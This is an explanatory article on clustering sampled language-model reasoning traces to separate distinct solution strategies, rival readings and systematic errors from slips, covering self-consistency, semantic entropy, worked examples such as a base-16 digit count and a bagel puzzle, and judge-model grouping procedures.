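# Telling distinct solution strategies from noise by clustering sampled reasoning traces

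## Why counting answers does not explain disagreement

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a hard question, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This writing, including the answer, is called a reasoning trace, a "rollout" or a "chain of thought". A model given the same question a hundred times will write a hundred different traces, which may end in two or three different answers. Clustering traces means grouping them by something they share, such as the method they follow, a step they repeat or a claim they rely on. Researchers do this to find out why the answers differ. The model may be following competing lines of argument, or following one line and sometimes making a mistake.

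Two older methods, self-consistency and semantic entropy, also sample repeated attempts at one question, but they use only the answers. Trace clustering takes repeated sampling from self-consistency and grouping by meaning from semantic entropy.

### Sampling and the answer distribution

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws the next token at random with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. When $T$ is near zero, the program almost always draws the most likely token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the program draws less likely tokens more often.

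A model chooses each token based on the text so far, so one early difference can make two traces diverge permanently. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examined the 5% most uncertain tokens in each trace and found that words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" came up often. This is consistent with traces branching at such words, but a word count does not prove that they do.

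Let $p(r, a \mid q)$ be the probability that the model, given question $q$, writes the reasoning $r$ and ends in the answer $a$. The answer distribution is then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r, a \mid q).$$

In practice, researchers estimate the probability of each answer from the share of sampled traces that end in it. This estimate counts all traces with the same answer together, however they reached it.

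### Self-consistency: a vote over answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many traces and returning the most common final answer. With $m$ traces ending in answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. They drew 40 traces per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% correct with greedy decoding to 74.4% with the vote.

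To explain this, they hypothesized that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes lead to scattered answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its trace, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than the plain vote, because the probabilities were about equal.

The vote requires answers that a program can match exactly. Wang and colleagues noted that voting on open-ended text would require a way to decide whether two answers agree.

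### Semantic entropy: a spread over meanings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?" A small model checks for entailment, and on 300 hand-labelled answers it was right 92.7% of the time for one dataset and 95.5% for another.

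The probability of a meaning $c$ is the total probability of all the answers $s$ that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those totals:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one meaning and grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 (in natural logarithms) if these count as three separate answers, but 0.33 if the two Paris answers are merged.

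*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version that needs only counts, not the model's probabilities. It estimates $p(c \mid x)$ as the fraction of sampled answers in group $c$. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives a worked example. A small model answered a multiple-choice question with D, and its token probabilities indicated no uncertainty. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, so the shares were 0.4 for D and 0.2 each for A, B and C, with an entropy of 1.922 bits. That was above the cutoff, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

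Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones across 30 combinations of task and model. It scored 0.790 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the exact wording. The result depends on how the answers are grouped. In one of their examples, the entailment check separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, so a model that could give the correct date was scored as uncertain. Rare meanings may also never appear in a handful of samples, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the counting version of semantic entropy underestimates the true entropy.

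### Answer-level methods in 2025 and 2026

Both methods remain in use. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) still describes self-consistency as the simplest and most widely used method of its kind. But stronger models leave less room for improvement. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 98% with one trace to 99.6% with fifteen, which took about fifteen times as much computation. A second model picked the most consistent answer, so this was not quite a plain vote. Loo considers the extra computation wasteful, and that is hard to dispute. The result is less convincing as evidence against voting itself, since the extra traces recovered 1.6 of the 2 percentage points left to gain.

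Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, corrects for this by dividing each gain by the room left for improvement. On MATH-500, going from one trace to eight closed a quarter of the remaining gap, both for models that write out long reasoning and for those that do not. Althoubi also explains when a vote can matter. If most traces are right, the vote is right almost regardless of how the errors are distributed, and if none is right, no vote can help. Turning on a model's reasoning mode cut the average share of questions with fewer than half the traces correct from 0.369 to 0.136.

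Althoubi tried weighting answers by various signals of the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, point out that drawing more samples may reduce random variation but leave a shared systematic error unchanged. Semantic entropy is also poor at detecting such errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that it performed near or below chance when the model repeated an error in every sample.

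Other systems now use semantic entropy as a component. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses it to pick traces worth training on, taking low entropy as a sign of reliability. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) treat low entropy as a warning. They look for models whose answers to a sensitive question are unusually uniform and differ from other models' answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) defines the same quantity over the latest steps of a single trace, where a low value means that the reasoning has begun to repeat itself. This applies the measure to the reasoning rather than the answer, but the paper's system uses a faster similarity check because grouping steps while the model runs would slow it down.

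### What a tally of 19s and 20s leaves out

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed in detail one model's trace on the question "How many binary digits does the base-16 number 66666 have?" Later work has also examined this question.

One strategy, meaning the overall method a trace uses to get from question to answer, is to convert the number to decimal. In base 16 each place is worth sixteen times the place to its right, so the number is

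$$6 \cdot 16^4 + 6 \cdot 16^3 + 6 \cdot 16^2 + 6 \cdot 16 + 6 = 419{,}430.$$

This lies between $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ and $2^{19} = 524{,}288$, so it has 19 binary digits. The other strategy is to count digits. Each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits, so five of them give 20. But the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and a leading zero does not count, so the answer is 20 − 1 = 19. A trace that answers 20 used the counting strategy but did not subtract the leading zero.

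Suppose that 70 of 100 traces answer 19 and 30 answer 20. The vote returns 19. The entropy is 0.88 bits, and entailment adds nothing here, because two different numbers never mean the same. Very different sets of traces could lie behind those figures, as these hypothetical counts show:

| | Convert to decimal, answer 19 | Count and drop the zero, answer 19 | Count and forget the zero, answer 20 |
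|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Set B | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Set C | 35 | 35 | 30 |

In set A, the model has a single strategy and carries it out badly three times in ten. These failures could be slips, which are local errors that do not regularly recur when the model tries the step again. In set B, conversion always works and counting always fails, so the choice of strategy determines the answer. Although the vote and the entropy are identical for all three sets, someone trying to improve the model would check the last step in set A and steer the model towards conversion in set B.

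Real traces are messier than the table. *Global CoT analysis*, an Alignment Forum post about chain-of-thought (CoT) traces, identified the same two strategies in a large sample of traces on this problem and found that many traces switch back and forth between them. One trace changed strategy four times. In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the model first gets 20 by counting, then starts converting the number to decimal in the thirteenth sentence. This gives 19, which conflicts with its first answer, so it rechecks its arithmetic and finally works out that leading zeros do not count. A tally records only the final 19. Traces on the ten problems that Bogdan and colleagues chose averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, but a vote uses only the final answer from each.

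Some of the variation has nothing to do with either strategy. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) describes a trace on the same problem in which a smaller model misreads "base 16" as "base 6" but soon recovers. The same wrong answer can also have different causes. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) uses a model to write several different flawed arguments for each of a set of students' wrong answers to mathematics problems. To check an argument, the researchers hide its final answer and test whether a model that continues the reasoning reaches the same wrong answer as the student.

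There is also some direct evidence that traces carry information about correctness that the answer does not. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that how firmly a model states its answer does not separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. The paper contrasts this with an experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut traces short and had the model finish them again. In all 20 pairings of model and benchmark, correct traces led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones did. This signal scored between 0.54, barely above guessing, and 0.80.

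### Tools for grouping text

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *VecCISC* (2026) computes one embedding for each whole trace, while Bogdan and colleagues embed single sentences. High similarity may reflect shared wording more than shared method.

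Agglomerative clustering starts with each item in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until none are similar enough. *Global CoT analysis* measures the similarity of two groups by their least similar pair of items, one from each group, and stops merging when that similarity would fall below 0.75. This prevents a long chain of items, each similar to the next, from forming a single group when the items at its ends are dissimilar.

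In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, $k$, in advance. The algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns $k$ groups even if the data have no natural groups.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups in a clustering are. For one item, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the items of the nearest other group. The item's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. The clustering's score is the average over all items. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) ran k-means on 2,000 traces, described by weighted counts of their words and word pairs, for every $k$ from 3 to 10, and the best score was 0.088. Clearly separated groups usually score above 0.5, so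 these traces did not form clearly separated groups, at least by their vocabulary.

A judge model is a language model that decides which texts belong together. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment between short answers. *FlowBalance* (2026) uses a judge for the harder task of grouping whole solutions. One prompt is used to summarize the strategy each trace actually attempted, and another to have the judge group the summaries. Judges can ignore differences in wording that mislead an embedding, but they make other mistakes.

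### Whole traces, steps and claims

Using any of these tools requires choosing a unit of analysis. If the unit is the whole trace, the groups should correspond to strategies. In the base-16 problem, a trace that counts to 20 should then be grouped with one that counts to 20 and subtracts the zero. A trace that tries both strategies does not clearly belong to any group.

A step is a short piece of a trace that does one thing, such as stating a fact or making a calculation. Grouping steps would put every step that arrives at 419,430 together, however the model phrases it. Each trace would then be a path through the groups, which would make switches between strategies visible.

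A claim is a proposition that a trace asserts and relies on, and that another trace can share or deny. Farquhar and colleagues used claims when they applied semantic entropy to biographies written by GPT-4. Regenerated sentences often dealt with a different part of the person's life, so comparing them was a poor way to measure the model's uncertainty about the facts. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims and tested each one separately. In the base-16 problem, the claim to compare is whether the leading zero counts as a digit. Grouping by strategy puts together two traces that disagree about this.

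## What makes two traces the same strategy

In the base-16 problem, the two strategies are easy to tell apart because only one converts to decimal along the way. On most questions the difference is less obvious. To find out whether a model's answers vary with its strategy, researchers need a rule for when two traces follow the same strategy, and another for the errors a model can make while following it.

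Psychologists had this problem with children's arithmetic. For about 15 years they widely accepted that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one, so that for 3 + 6 a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and average times did. For a 1987 paper on "the perils of averaging data over strategies", Robert Siegler also asked children how they had solved each problem. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) reports that the children described five strategies and that most used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials, although the average times still fitted the counting-up model.

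Siegler then split the times by reported strategy. The model explained 86% of the variation on trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, and less than 40% on trials where they reported any other strategy. The children's reports were therefore mostly accurate, and averaging the times had hidden the variety of strategies. But in a later experiment, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

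### Strategy and surface variation

If a strategy is a trace's overall method, surface variation is anything that can differ between two traces with the same method, such as wording, notation, layout or the order of independent steps. The two definitions depend on each other, so neither is much use until someone specifies what counts as a change of method.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, point out that earlier studies of mathematical reasoning used judge models to compare solutions without defining the kind of difference they were measuring. In their own definition, two solutions follow different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

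- mathematical tools, meaning the techniques a solution uses (algebra or geometry, for example)
- structural set-up, such as introducing an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- representational viewpoint, such as describing a figure by coordinates or reasoning about its lines and angles without them.

Rewriting $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$ changes none of these, so it is surface variation. In one of their examples, two solutions both use the discriminant, the quantity $b^2 - 4ac$ that determines how many real roots a quadratic equation has. They differ only in local algebra, so they count as one approach. A third solution uses a different mechanism but shares much of its notation with one of them. The two discriminant solutions were further apart on standard measures of text difference than the third solution and the one whose notation it shares.

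Annotators applied the definition fairly consistently, agreeing on 80% of pairs, but the word "meaningfully" leaves room for judgement. In the base-16 problem, converting to decimal and counting digits use different tools. But once a model has converted the number to 419,430, it can either compare that with powers of two or halve it repeatedly and count the halvings. Someone could call these different tools or treat them as details of the conversion strategy.

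Sometimes a model states an answer from memory with no working. Siegler counted this as a strategy, called retrieval, and doing the same for traces is reasonable because a remembered answer can be wrong in ways that a calculation cannot. A model may also name one method in its trace and use another. The method used is the better basis for grouping, because the named one contributes nothing to the written derivation. Traces that switch methods midway need more than one label.

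A bigger limitation is that Lee and colleagues define approaches only for correct solutions to the same problem, and on a question with one right answer those solutions all give the same answer. Anyone studying disagreement has to extend the definition to wrong solutions, where it is harder to tell a different method from a failed attempt at a familiar one.

### The problem of grain

Suppose that a model has to solve $x^2 - 5x = 6$. It can factor the equation into $(x - 6)(x + 1) = 0$. It can complete the square, which gives $(x - \tfrac{5}{2})^2 = \tfrac{49}{4}$. Or it can put the numbers into the quadratic formula:

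$$x = \frac{5 \pm \sqrt{25 + 24}}{2} = \frac{5 \pm 7}{2}.$$

All three routes give 6 and −1. A teacher who covers each in a separate lesson would call them three strategies. But completing the square on $ax^2 + bx + c = 0$ gives the quadratic formula, so there is a case for counting two. Compared with a trace that plots the curve and reads off where it crosses the x-axis, all three are algebra and could be counted as one.

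| What traces must share to count as one strategy | Groups among traces that factor, complete the square or use the formula |
|---|---|
| Branch of mathematics | One |
| Underlying idea | Two: factoring, and completing the square (including the formula) |
| Named method | Three |
| Detailed operations | More, since a model can factor by trying pairs of integers or by splitting the middle term |

The definition from Lee and colleagues leaves open how finely to divide traces into strategies. It mentions techniques, which suggests three groups, but its example of algebra against geometry suggests one.

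How finely to group traces depends on the purpose. Groups meant to explain why answers differ must be fine enough to separate methods that fail in different ways. But an analyst cannot choose a grouping only by how uniform the answers are within each group, because splitting groups further never makes the answers less uniform overall. Putting every trace in its own group would remove all disagreement within groups without explaining why the answers differ.

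Mathematicians have the same difficulty with proofs. David Hilbert considered including a twenty-fourth problem in his 1900 list of open problems but left it out. Thiele (2003) published it from Hilbert's notebooks in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*. The problem mainly concerns how to find the simplest proof of a theorem, but Hilbert added that anyone with two proofs should keep working until they have derived each from the other, or until it is clear what different assumptions and aids the proofs use.

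Straßburger (2019), in *The Problem of Proof Identity*, wrote that there was still no satisfactory way to tell when two proofs are the same. Two existing answers are trivial. Under the first, proofs are the same if they prove the same theorem, and under the second, only if they match symbol for symbol. For traces, the first would mean grouping by final answer, and the second would mean treating every differently worded trace as a separate strategy.

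A more serious proposal is to reduce both proofs to a standard form and compare the results. One way is to remove each lemma, or intermediate result, by writing out its proof wherever the main proof uses it. Fürstenberg proved that there are infinitely many primes using topology, a branch of mathematics that studies shape and continuity, while Euclid's proof uses only arithmetic. Removing the lemmas from Fürstenberg's proof produces Euclid's, so by this standard they are the same strategy even though they use different tools. Straßburger objects to comparing proofs this way because the lemmas carry crucial information, which is also a good reason not to strip a trace down to its bare calculations.

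The mathematician Timothy Gowers has also asked on his blog when two proofs are essentially the same. Mathematicians can often tell a minor variant of an old proof from a radically new one, but no formal test reproduces those judgements. Some cases are harder to judge. *Only one proof*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, compares two proofs of the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Both proofs depend on finding a set of map fragments with the same two properties. The writer answers "Yes and no" when asking whether the proofs are essentially the same, and suggests that differences between arguments seem smaller to more powerful minds.

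Clustering also requires that if trace A uses the same strategy as B, and B the same strategy as C, then A and C end up together. Judgements of sameness may not work this way. For example, one trace might solve a quadratic equation by completing the square with the given numbers, a second might complete the square with letters and then substitute the numbers, and a third might quote the quadratic formula. Each differs only slightly from the one before, but many people would say the first and third use different strategies. Any clustering must either separate two similar traces or group all three together. Computer scientists have raised the same doubt about when two programs express the same algorithm.

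### Reasoning style

Several large studies classify traces by features of reasoning style, such as how often the model backtracks, checks its work or tries out a hypothesis. Two traces can share these features and still use different methods to solve the problem. These studies are easy to confuse with work on solution strategies, partly because some of them use the word "strategy".

*The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes its categories as reasoning strategies. The researchers used a language model to list contrasts between ways of reasoning, such as top-down and bottom-up, in traces from three models. They embedded the resulting 4,057 contrasts and clustered them into six dimensions, including the type of reasoning a trace uses and what it focuses on when checking its work. A judge model then gave each trace one of two labels on each dimension. Earlier work had looked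 for four fixed behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Human raters found analyses based on those four behaviours reasonable in 51% of cases, compared with 92% to 97% for the stages of the new method. But even a perfect set of the new labels would not identify the strategy, because a top-down trace about the base-16 problem could convert to decimal or count digits.

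*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) goes further in removing the subject matter. It clusters sentences by the three-token phrases that open them and finds seven recurring moves, including backtracking, inferring and hypothesizing. The moves appeared in every model family and subject area in a collection of 44,662 traces from 12 models. They can appear so widely because sentence openings contain so little of the mathematics.

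A third system comes from research on human problem solving. Alan Schoenfeld studied videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud, and divided their work into episodes such as planning and checking. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses eight labels for sentences in traces: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor and answer. GPT-5 applied them to 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 problems. Its labels matched human labels 86% of the time on a hand-labelled sample. The "plan" label marks a sentence where the model commits to a concrete approach, but does not record which approach.

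Grouping traces by style produces different groups from grouping them by strategy. For example, one trace might count digits directly, another might count them but backtrack five times, and a third might also backtrack five times while converting to decimal.

Style still carries information about errors. Li and colleagues found that in correct solutions, exploration more often led to monitoring or fresh analysis, while in incorrect ones the model tended to carry on calculating or stop too early. A classifier that used the moves from *ReasonOps* separated right from wrong attempts at the same problem with a score of 0.701 (guessing would score 0.5). Such a classifier could help a researcher find traces likely to contain a mistake, but it would not identify the mistake or the arguments that led to competing answers.

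### Slips and systematic errors

A trace can follow a good strategy and still go wrong. Research on subtraction offers a precedent for distinguishing slips from systematic errors. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) described a system for explaining students' mistakes rather than only identifying them, and called the causes "bugs". VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, describes bugs as small, local misconceptions and says students had a surprisingly large variety of them. For example, a student might borrow from the next column in every subtraction, even when the digits don't require it.

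In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) diagnosed a bug only when a slightly altered version of the correct procedure reproduced the student's answers to an entire test. A diagnosis therefore predicted which problems the student would get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They accepted that students also made random errors, which looked like slips (unintended actions).

They theorized that students who are missing part of a procedure eventually get stuck, for instance when they have to borrow from a zero, and improvise a repair. Different repairs to the same gap produce different bugs, so different wrong answers may share a cause.

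With a language model, researchers can run a test that was impossible with children. They can return the model to the point just before an error and have it try again with no memory of the previous attempt. The technique of fixing the first part of a trace and generating many continuations is known as prefix resampling. Let $h$ be the text of the trace up to the step in question, and $e$ a particular error. The recurrence rate is

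$$\rho(e \mid q, h) = \Pr(\text{the model makes error } e \text{ at the next step} \mid q, h).$$

A slip is a local execution error that leaves the strategy unchanged and rarely recurs across attempts, while a systematic error is a local error that recurs often. An error that occurs in 2 of 100 attempts is clearly a slip, and one that occurs in 95 is clearly systematic. In set A of the hypothetical base-16 traces, the model omitted the leading zero in 30 of 100 attempts, which is harder to classify. Most attempts succeeded, but the failures all took the same form, unlike scattered arithmetic errors. Any cutoff between the two is a choice, so reporting the rate is more informative.

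The rate also depends on where the researchers cut the trace. Suppose a model misreads "base 16" as "base 6" in its first sentence. If $h$ includes that sentence, most continuations may repeat the misreading, but if $h$ ends before it, the misreading may never return. A fair test has to cut the trace before the error appears.

Recurrence on one question is also weaker evidence than Brown and VanLehn required, because they looked for the same faulty procedure across many problems. The base-16 error allows a similar test. A model that always multiplies the number of digits by four will give 20 as the number of binary digits in both 77777 and 88888. That is wrong for 77777, because its leading 7 is 0111 in binary, and right for 88888, because its leading 8 is 1000. A model that makes exactly this pattern of errors across many such numbers is probably using the faulty rule, while scattered errors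 are better explained by slips.

### Why sound methods cannot disagree

A rival line of argument is a strategy, a reading of the question or a premise that a group of traces shares and that leads them to a different answer from another group. It is natural to imagine two good methods that happen to reach different conclusions. For a well-defined question, the following argument rules this out:

1. On a given reading, the question has exactly one correct answer.
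2. A sound method, if the model applies it correctly, gives the correct answer to the question as the model reads it.
3. Two groups of traces read the question in the same way, and each group applies a sound method correctly.
4. Both groups therefore give the correct answer, so they agree.

If the groups reach different answers to a well-defined question, the third statement must be false. At least one group uses an unsound method, misapplies a sound one, or answers a different reading of the question.

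Some questions do not have a single correct answer. The equation $x^2 - 5x = 6$ has two solutions, so one trace can report only 6 and another only −1 without either making a false statement. Questions of taste and many questions of policy are similarly open. The definition of a sound method also excludes estimates and rules of thumb. Two reasonable ways of estimating a city's population may give different figures even when carried out perfectly.

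Within these limits the argument holds, but it can be hard to tell an unsound method from a sound one misapplied. A trace that ends in 20 on the base-16 problem may follow the unsound method "multiply the number of digits by four", or it may misapply the sound method "multiply by four and subtract any leading zeros". The written steps can be the same in both cases. This is the problem of grain again, because the more detail a description of the method includes, the more errors count as part of the method. Brown and VanLehn treated a bug as a procedure in its own right, which suggests that a systematic error and an unsound strategy differ mainly in how far they depart from the correct procedure.

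Strategy still matters, because a model can misapply some sound methods much more often than others. A systematic error confined to one strategy can divide the answers just as a rival reading of the problem can. For example, counting digits is a sound method if the model includes the leading zero, but in set B of the hypothetical traces it never did. Strategy therefore predicts the answer perfectly in set B, even though the immediate cause is an omission at one step.

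### One wrong answer, several sources

Traces that agree on a wrong answer may also have little else in common. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* includes a problem about bracelets that each need 12 large beads and twice as many small ones. Caitlin has 528 beads, half of them large and half small. The small beads run out first, so she can make $264 / 24 = 11$ bracelets. Several traces instead reach 22:

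- One wrongly assumes that the large beads will run out first and calculates $264 / 12$.
- Another works out both limits, 22 and 11, and takes the higher one because Caitlin wants to make as many bracelets as possible.
- Another divides all 528 beads by the 24 small beads in each bracelet.

The first two of these make the same calculation for different reasons. Grouping by answer would merge all three, and grouping by the final calculation would still merge the first two. A tutor would need to correct a different belief in each.

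The researchers simulated these mistakes by taking wrong answers from MathDial, a set of tutoring examples generated with GPT-3.5, and having Claude Sonnet 4 play a seventh-grade student who reached each one. They sampled 12 traces per wrong answer, filtered them for realism and consistency, and had a judge model keep one for each distinct misconception. Of the 1,848 questions that had traces left, 52.6% had at least two traces.

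That share may overstate the number of real alternatives, since Claude knew the answer it had to reach. The filter was supposed to remove traces that find the right answer and then change it for no good reason, but some seem to have passed. In one problem, Jason has to drive 120 miles in an hour and a half and spends the first half hour at 60 mph, so he must average 90 mph for the rest. The researchers kept three traces that answer 60. One works out 90 and then replaces it with 60 because Jason "already drove at 60 mph". Another also reaches 90, then divides it by 1.5 hours and treats the result as a speed. The bracelet traces are better evidence that one wrong answer can have several coherent sources, but they do not show how often this happens when a model makes mistakes unprompted.

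A model can also reach the right answer from a flawed beginning. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to continue students' faulty working without correcting it, and gave it examples to follow, it still reached the correct answer 70.7% of the time and the student's answer only 25.7% of the time. A rival line of argument that "leads to" an answer makes that answer more likely, by an amount that depends on the model.

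### Rival readings of the bagel puzzle

Someone puts a bagel flat on a table and cuts it in half vertically. How many holes do the two pieces have in total?

Cutting the bagel perpendicular to the table leaves two C-shaped pieces with no holes, so the answer is 0. But people usually halve a bagel for a sandwich by cutting parallel to its flat side, which leaves two rings with one hole each. A model that assumes this cut will answer 2. Researchers who used the puzzle to test methods of grouping traces treated 0 as correct, and the wording supports that answer. The sandwich cut still counts as a competing line of argument if a group of traces shares that interpretation and the reasoning that follows from it is sound.

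There also seems to be another route to 2. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the beginning of a trace by Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with 20 of Claude's other traces on the puzzle, and asked it to predict what answers continuations of that beginning would reach. Claude had already written in the beginning that a vertical cut would be perpendicular to the table. Gemini predicted that 84% of continuations would answer 0 and 16% would answer 2, because Claude sometimes pictures the C-shaped pieces correctly but counts the gap in each as a hole. This is one model's interpretation of a few traces, and the percentages are predictions. If the interpretation is right, some traces that answer 2 use a rival reading of the puzzle, while others use the correct reading but make an error.

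Even without that error, grouping by method would fail to explain the disagreement. Suppose that some traces count holes by picturing the pieces, while others use topology, where a C-shaped piece has no hole because it can straighten into a rod. If both methods are carried out correctly, the answers are:

| Method | Cut perpendicular to the table | Sandwich cut |
|---|---|---|
| Picture the pieces | 0 | 2 |
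| Use topology | 0 | 2 |

The rows divide the traces by method and the columns divide them by reading. Each reading gives only one answer, so a researcher trying to explain the disagreement would need to group the traces by reading. Grouping them by method would also be accurate, and useful to someone studying the range of techniques a model knows, but each method gives both answers. If some traces also miscount the holes in the C-shaped pieces, the perpendicular column would contain both answers, and the researcher would have to divide it again by whether the model treats a gap as a hole.

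## Grouping whole traces by strategy

Researchers can embed each trace and cluster the vectors to group traces by method, but much of the text in a trace has little to do with its method. Solutions to the same problem tend to restate the same conditions, set up the same quantities and present the answer in the same way. Across 20 mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues found that a typical word in a correct solution appeared in about 61% of the correct solutions to that problem. Researchers can instead instruct a judge model to ignore the shared text and compare only the methods.

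### How a judge divides a set of traces

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers sample several traces on one problem and number them.
2. They write a prompt containing the problem, the numbered traces and a rule for when two traces use the same strategy.
3. The judge gives each trace a group label, often with a short description of the group.
4. A program reads the labels and counts the groups.

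Grouping whole traces by strategy assigns each trace to exactly one group. It takes less work than comparing every pair of traces, which would require 120 comparisons for 16 traces and 2,016 for 64. It also avoids the inconsistent groups that pairwise judgements can produce. However, a trace that switches strategy midway still gets only one label.

Researchers have mostly used such procedures to make models' solutions more varied, or to measure that variety, rather than to explain why answers differ. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) use the groups in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that score well. *Rewarding the Rare* gives extra weight to correct traces with a rare strategy. *Poly-EPO* scores sets of four traces, multiplying the share that are correct by the number of distinct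 strategies divided by four. Lee and colleagues and *FlowBalance* mainly use the groups to measure variety after training.

| Procedure | What the judge compares | Wrong traces | When traces count as different | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 full traces, with answers | Included | Their overall strategies are completely distinct | People matched the trained model's correct traces to known human solutions on 20 problems |
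| Orney and colleagues | 8 full traces, with answers | Included | They differ in overall framework or in the method used at a key step | No comparison with human groupings reported |
| *FlowBalance* | 16 summaries, in random order | Included, then left out of the results | They differ in mathematical representation or main tools | Judge does not know which traces are correct; no comparison with human groupings reported |
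| Lee and colleagues | Up to 8 full solutions, then one from each group | Excluded | The difference is substantial and changes the main route of the proof | Human labels for 80 pairs of solutions, and a second judge |

### One prompt, several stages

Hu and colleagues use three stages to separate judging which methods match from producing labels in a strict format. In the first, the judge states its criteria and then explains in ordinary prose which solutions belong together. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the one being trained, with 72 billion parameters against 7 billion in one case. In the second stage, another model extracts the groups from that explanation. It might list solutions 1 and 5 in group 1, solutions 3 and 4 in group 2, and solution 2 in group 3. The third stage converts this into a list with one group number per solution, [1, 3, 2, 2, 1]. Only the first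 stage requires mathematical judgement, but a copying error in either of the others would still put a trace in the wrong group. The paper's main text describes a single query that returns the groups directly, while its appendix gives the exact prompts for these three stages.

Long traces are another difficulty. Orney and colleagues put all eight traces into one prompt and acknowledge that this may stop working if traces become much longer. *FlowBalance* summarizes each trace first. GPT-5.5 reads the traces separately and records each one's main strategy, central mathematical representation, tools or theorems, and a short outline. The judge then groups the 16 summaries for one problem. The study used this method on 1,440 traces, covering 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition (AIME) and three ways of training a model.

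Summaries remove most differences in wording and length, but a model summarizing a flawed trace might describe the method the trace should have used. The researchers therefore instruct the model to describe the strategy actually attempted, without repairing the reasoning. If it repairs the reasoning anyway, the judge in the second stage cannot correct the mistake, because it has only the summary.

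Lee and colleagues work with up to 64 solutions per problem, too many to compare carefully at once. They split the solutions into chunks of at most eight and have the judge group each chunk. The judge then groups one representative from each of those groups, and every solution gets its representative's final label. This procedure cost about $7 for 150 problems.

If the judge splits one strategy into two groups within a chunk, the final pass can reunite them. But if it merges two strategies, only one of them may have a representative in the final pass, so the other can be missing from the final groups.

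### Where the judge draws the line

When Lee and colleagues first asked a judge to group solutions by approach, it often made too many groups, separating solutions that used the same idea but differed in notation, formatting or an extra step that checked the answer. The final prompt lists differences that do not count, such as variable names, the order of steps and the level of detail, and instructs the judge to merge groups when a distinction is unclear. Two solutions should usually go together if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both. Before finishing, the judge reviews every pair of groups and merges any that differ only in execution.

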